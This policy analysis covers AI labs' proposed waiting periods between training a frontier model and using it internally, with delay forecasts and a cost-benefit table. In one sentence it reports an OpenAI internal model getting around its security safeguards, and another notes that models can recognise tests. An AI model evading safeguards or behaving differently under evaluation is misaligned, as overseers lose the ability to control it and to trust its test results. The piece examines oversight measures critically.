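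The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the proposal that followed in November. A company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The waiting period is a threshold for using a model inside the company, where it can do harm before any public release.

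Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a wait after each new AI model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of the shortest period that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

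Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. The condition is

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > cost of the delay

Suppose that releasing the AI would prevent 10,000 deaths a day, and that we count only deaths. The table shows by how many percentage points each delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile.

| Wait after each model | Total delay | Deaths from the delay | Reduction needed if a catastrophe kills 8 billion | Reduction needed if it kills 100 million |
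|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 370,000 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 60 days | 126 days | 1.26 million | 0.016 | 1.26 |

For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, even a tiny reduction in its probability is enough to justify the 60-day wait, and counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. For one that would kill a million people, the wait would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, even if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe from 100% to zero. People who agree about the probabilities can therefore disagree about waiting if they have different catastrophes in mind.

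A delay reduces risk only if the company uses the time well. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is a benefit, but we can't tell from the number of fixes how much the chance of catastrophe fell. Spending the same six weeks rerunning tests that a model can recognise would not lower that chance.

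The company bears other costs. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge the competitive cost of slowing down. The article also reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its security safeguards. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

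The Straits Times sees the choice of 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, as a sign of investor pressure. Häggström thinks the pledge is very weak and compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei presents it as a first step and says the wait may get longer. To show that 14 days is the right length for now, Anthropic would have to publish how much risk it expects the wait to remove, and why another 46 days would remove too little to justify the delay.
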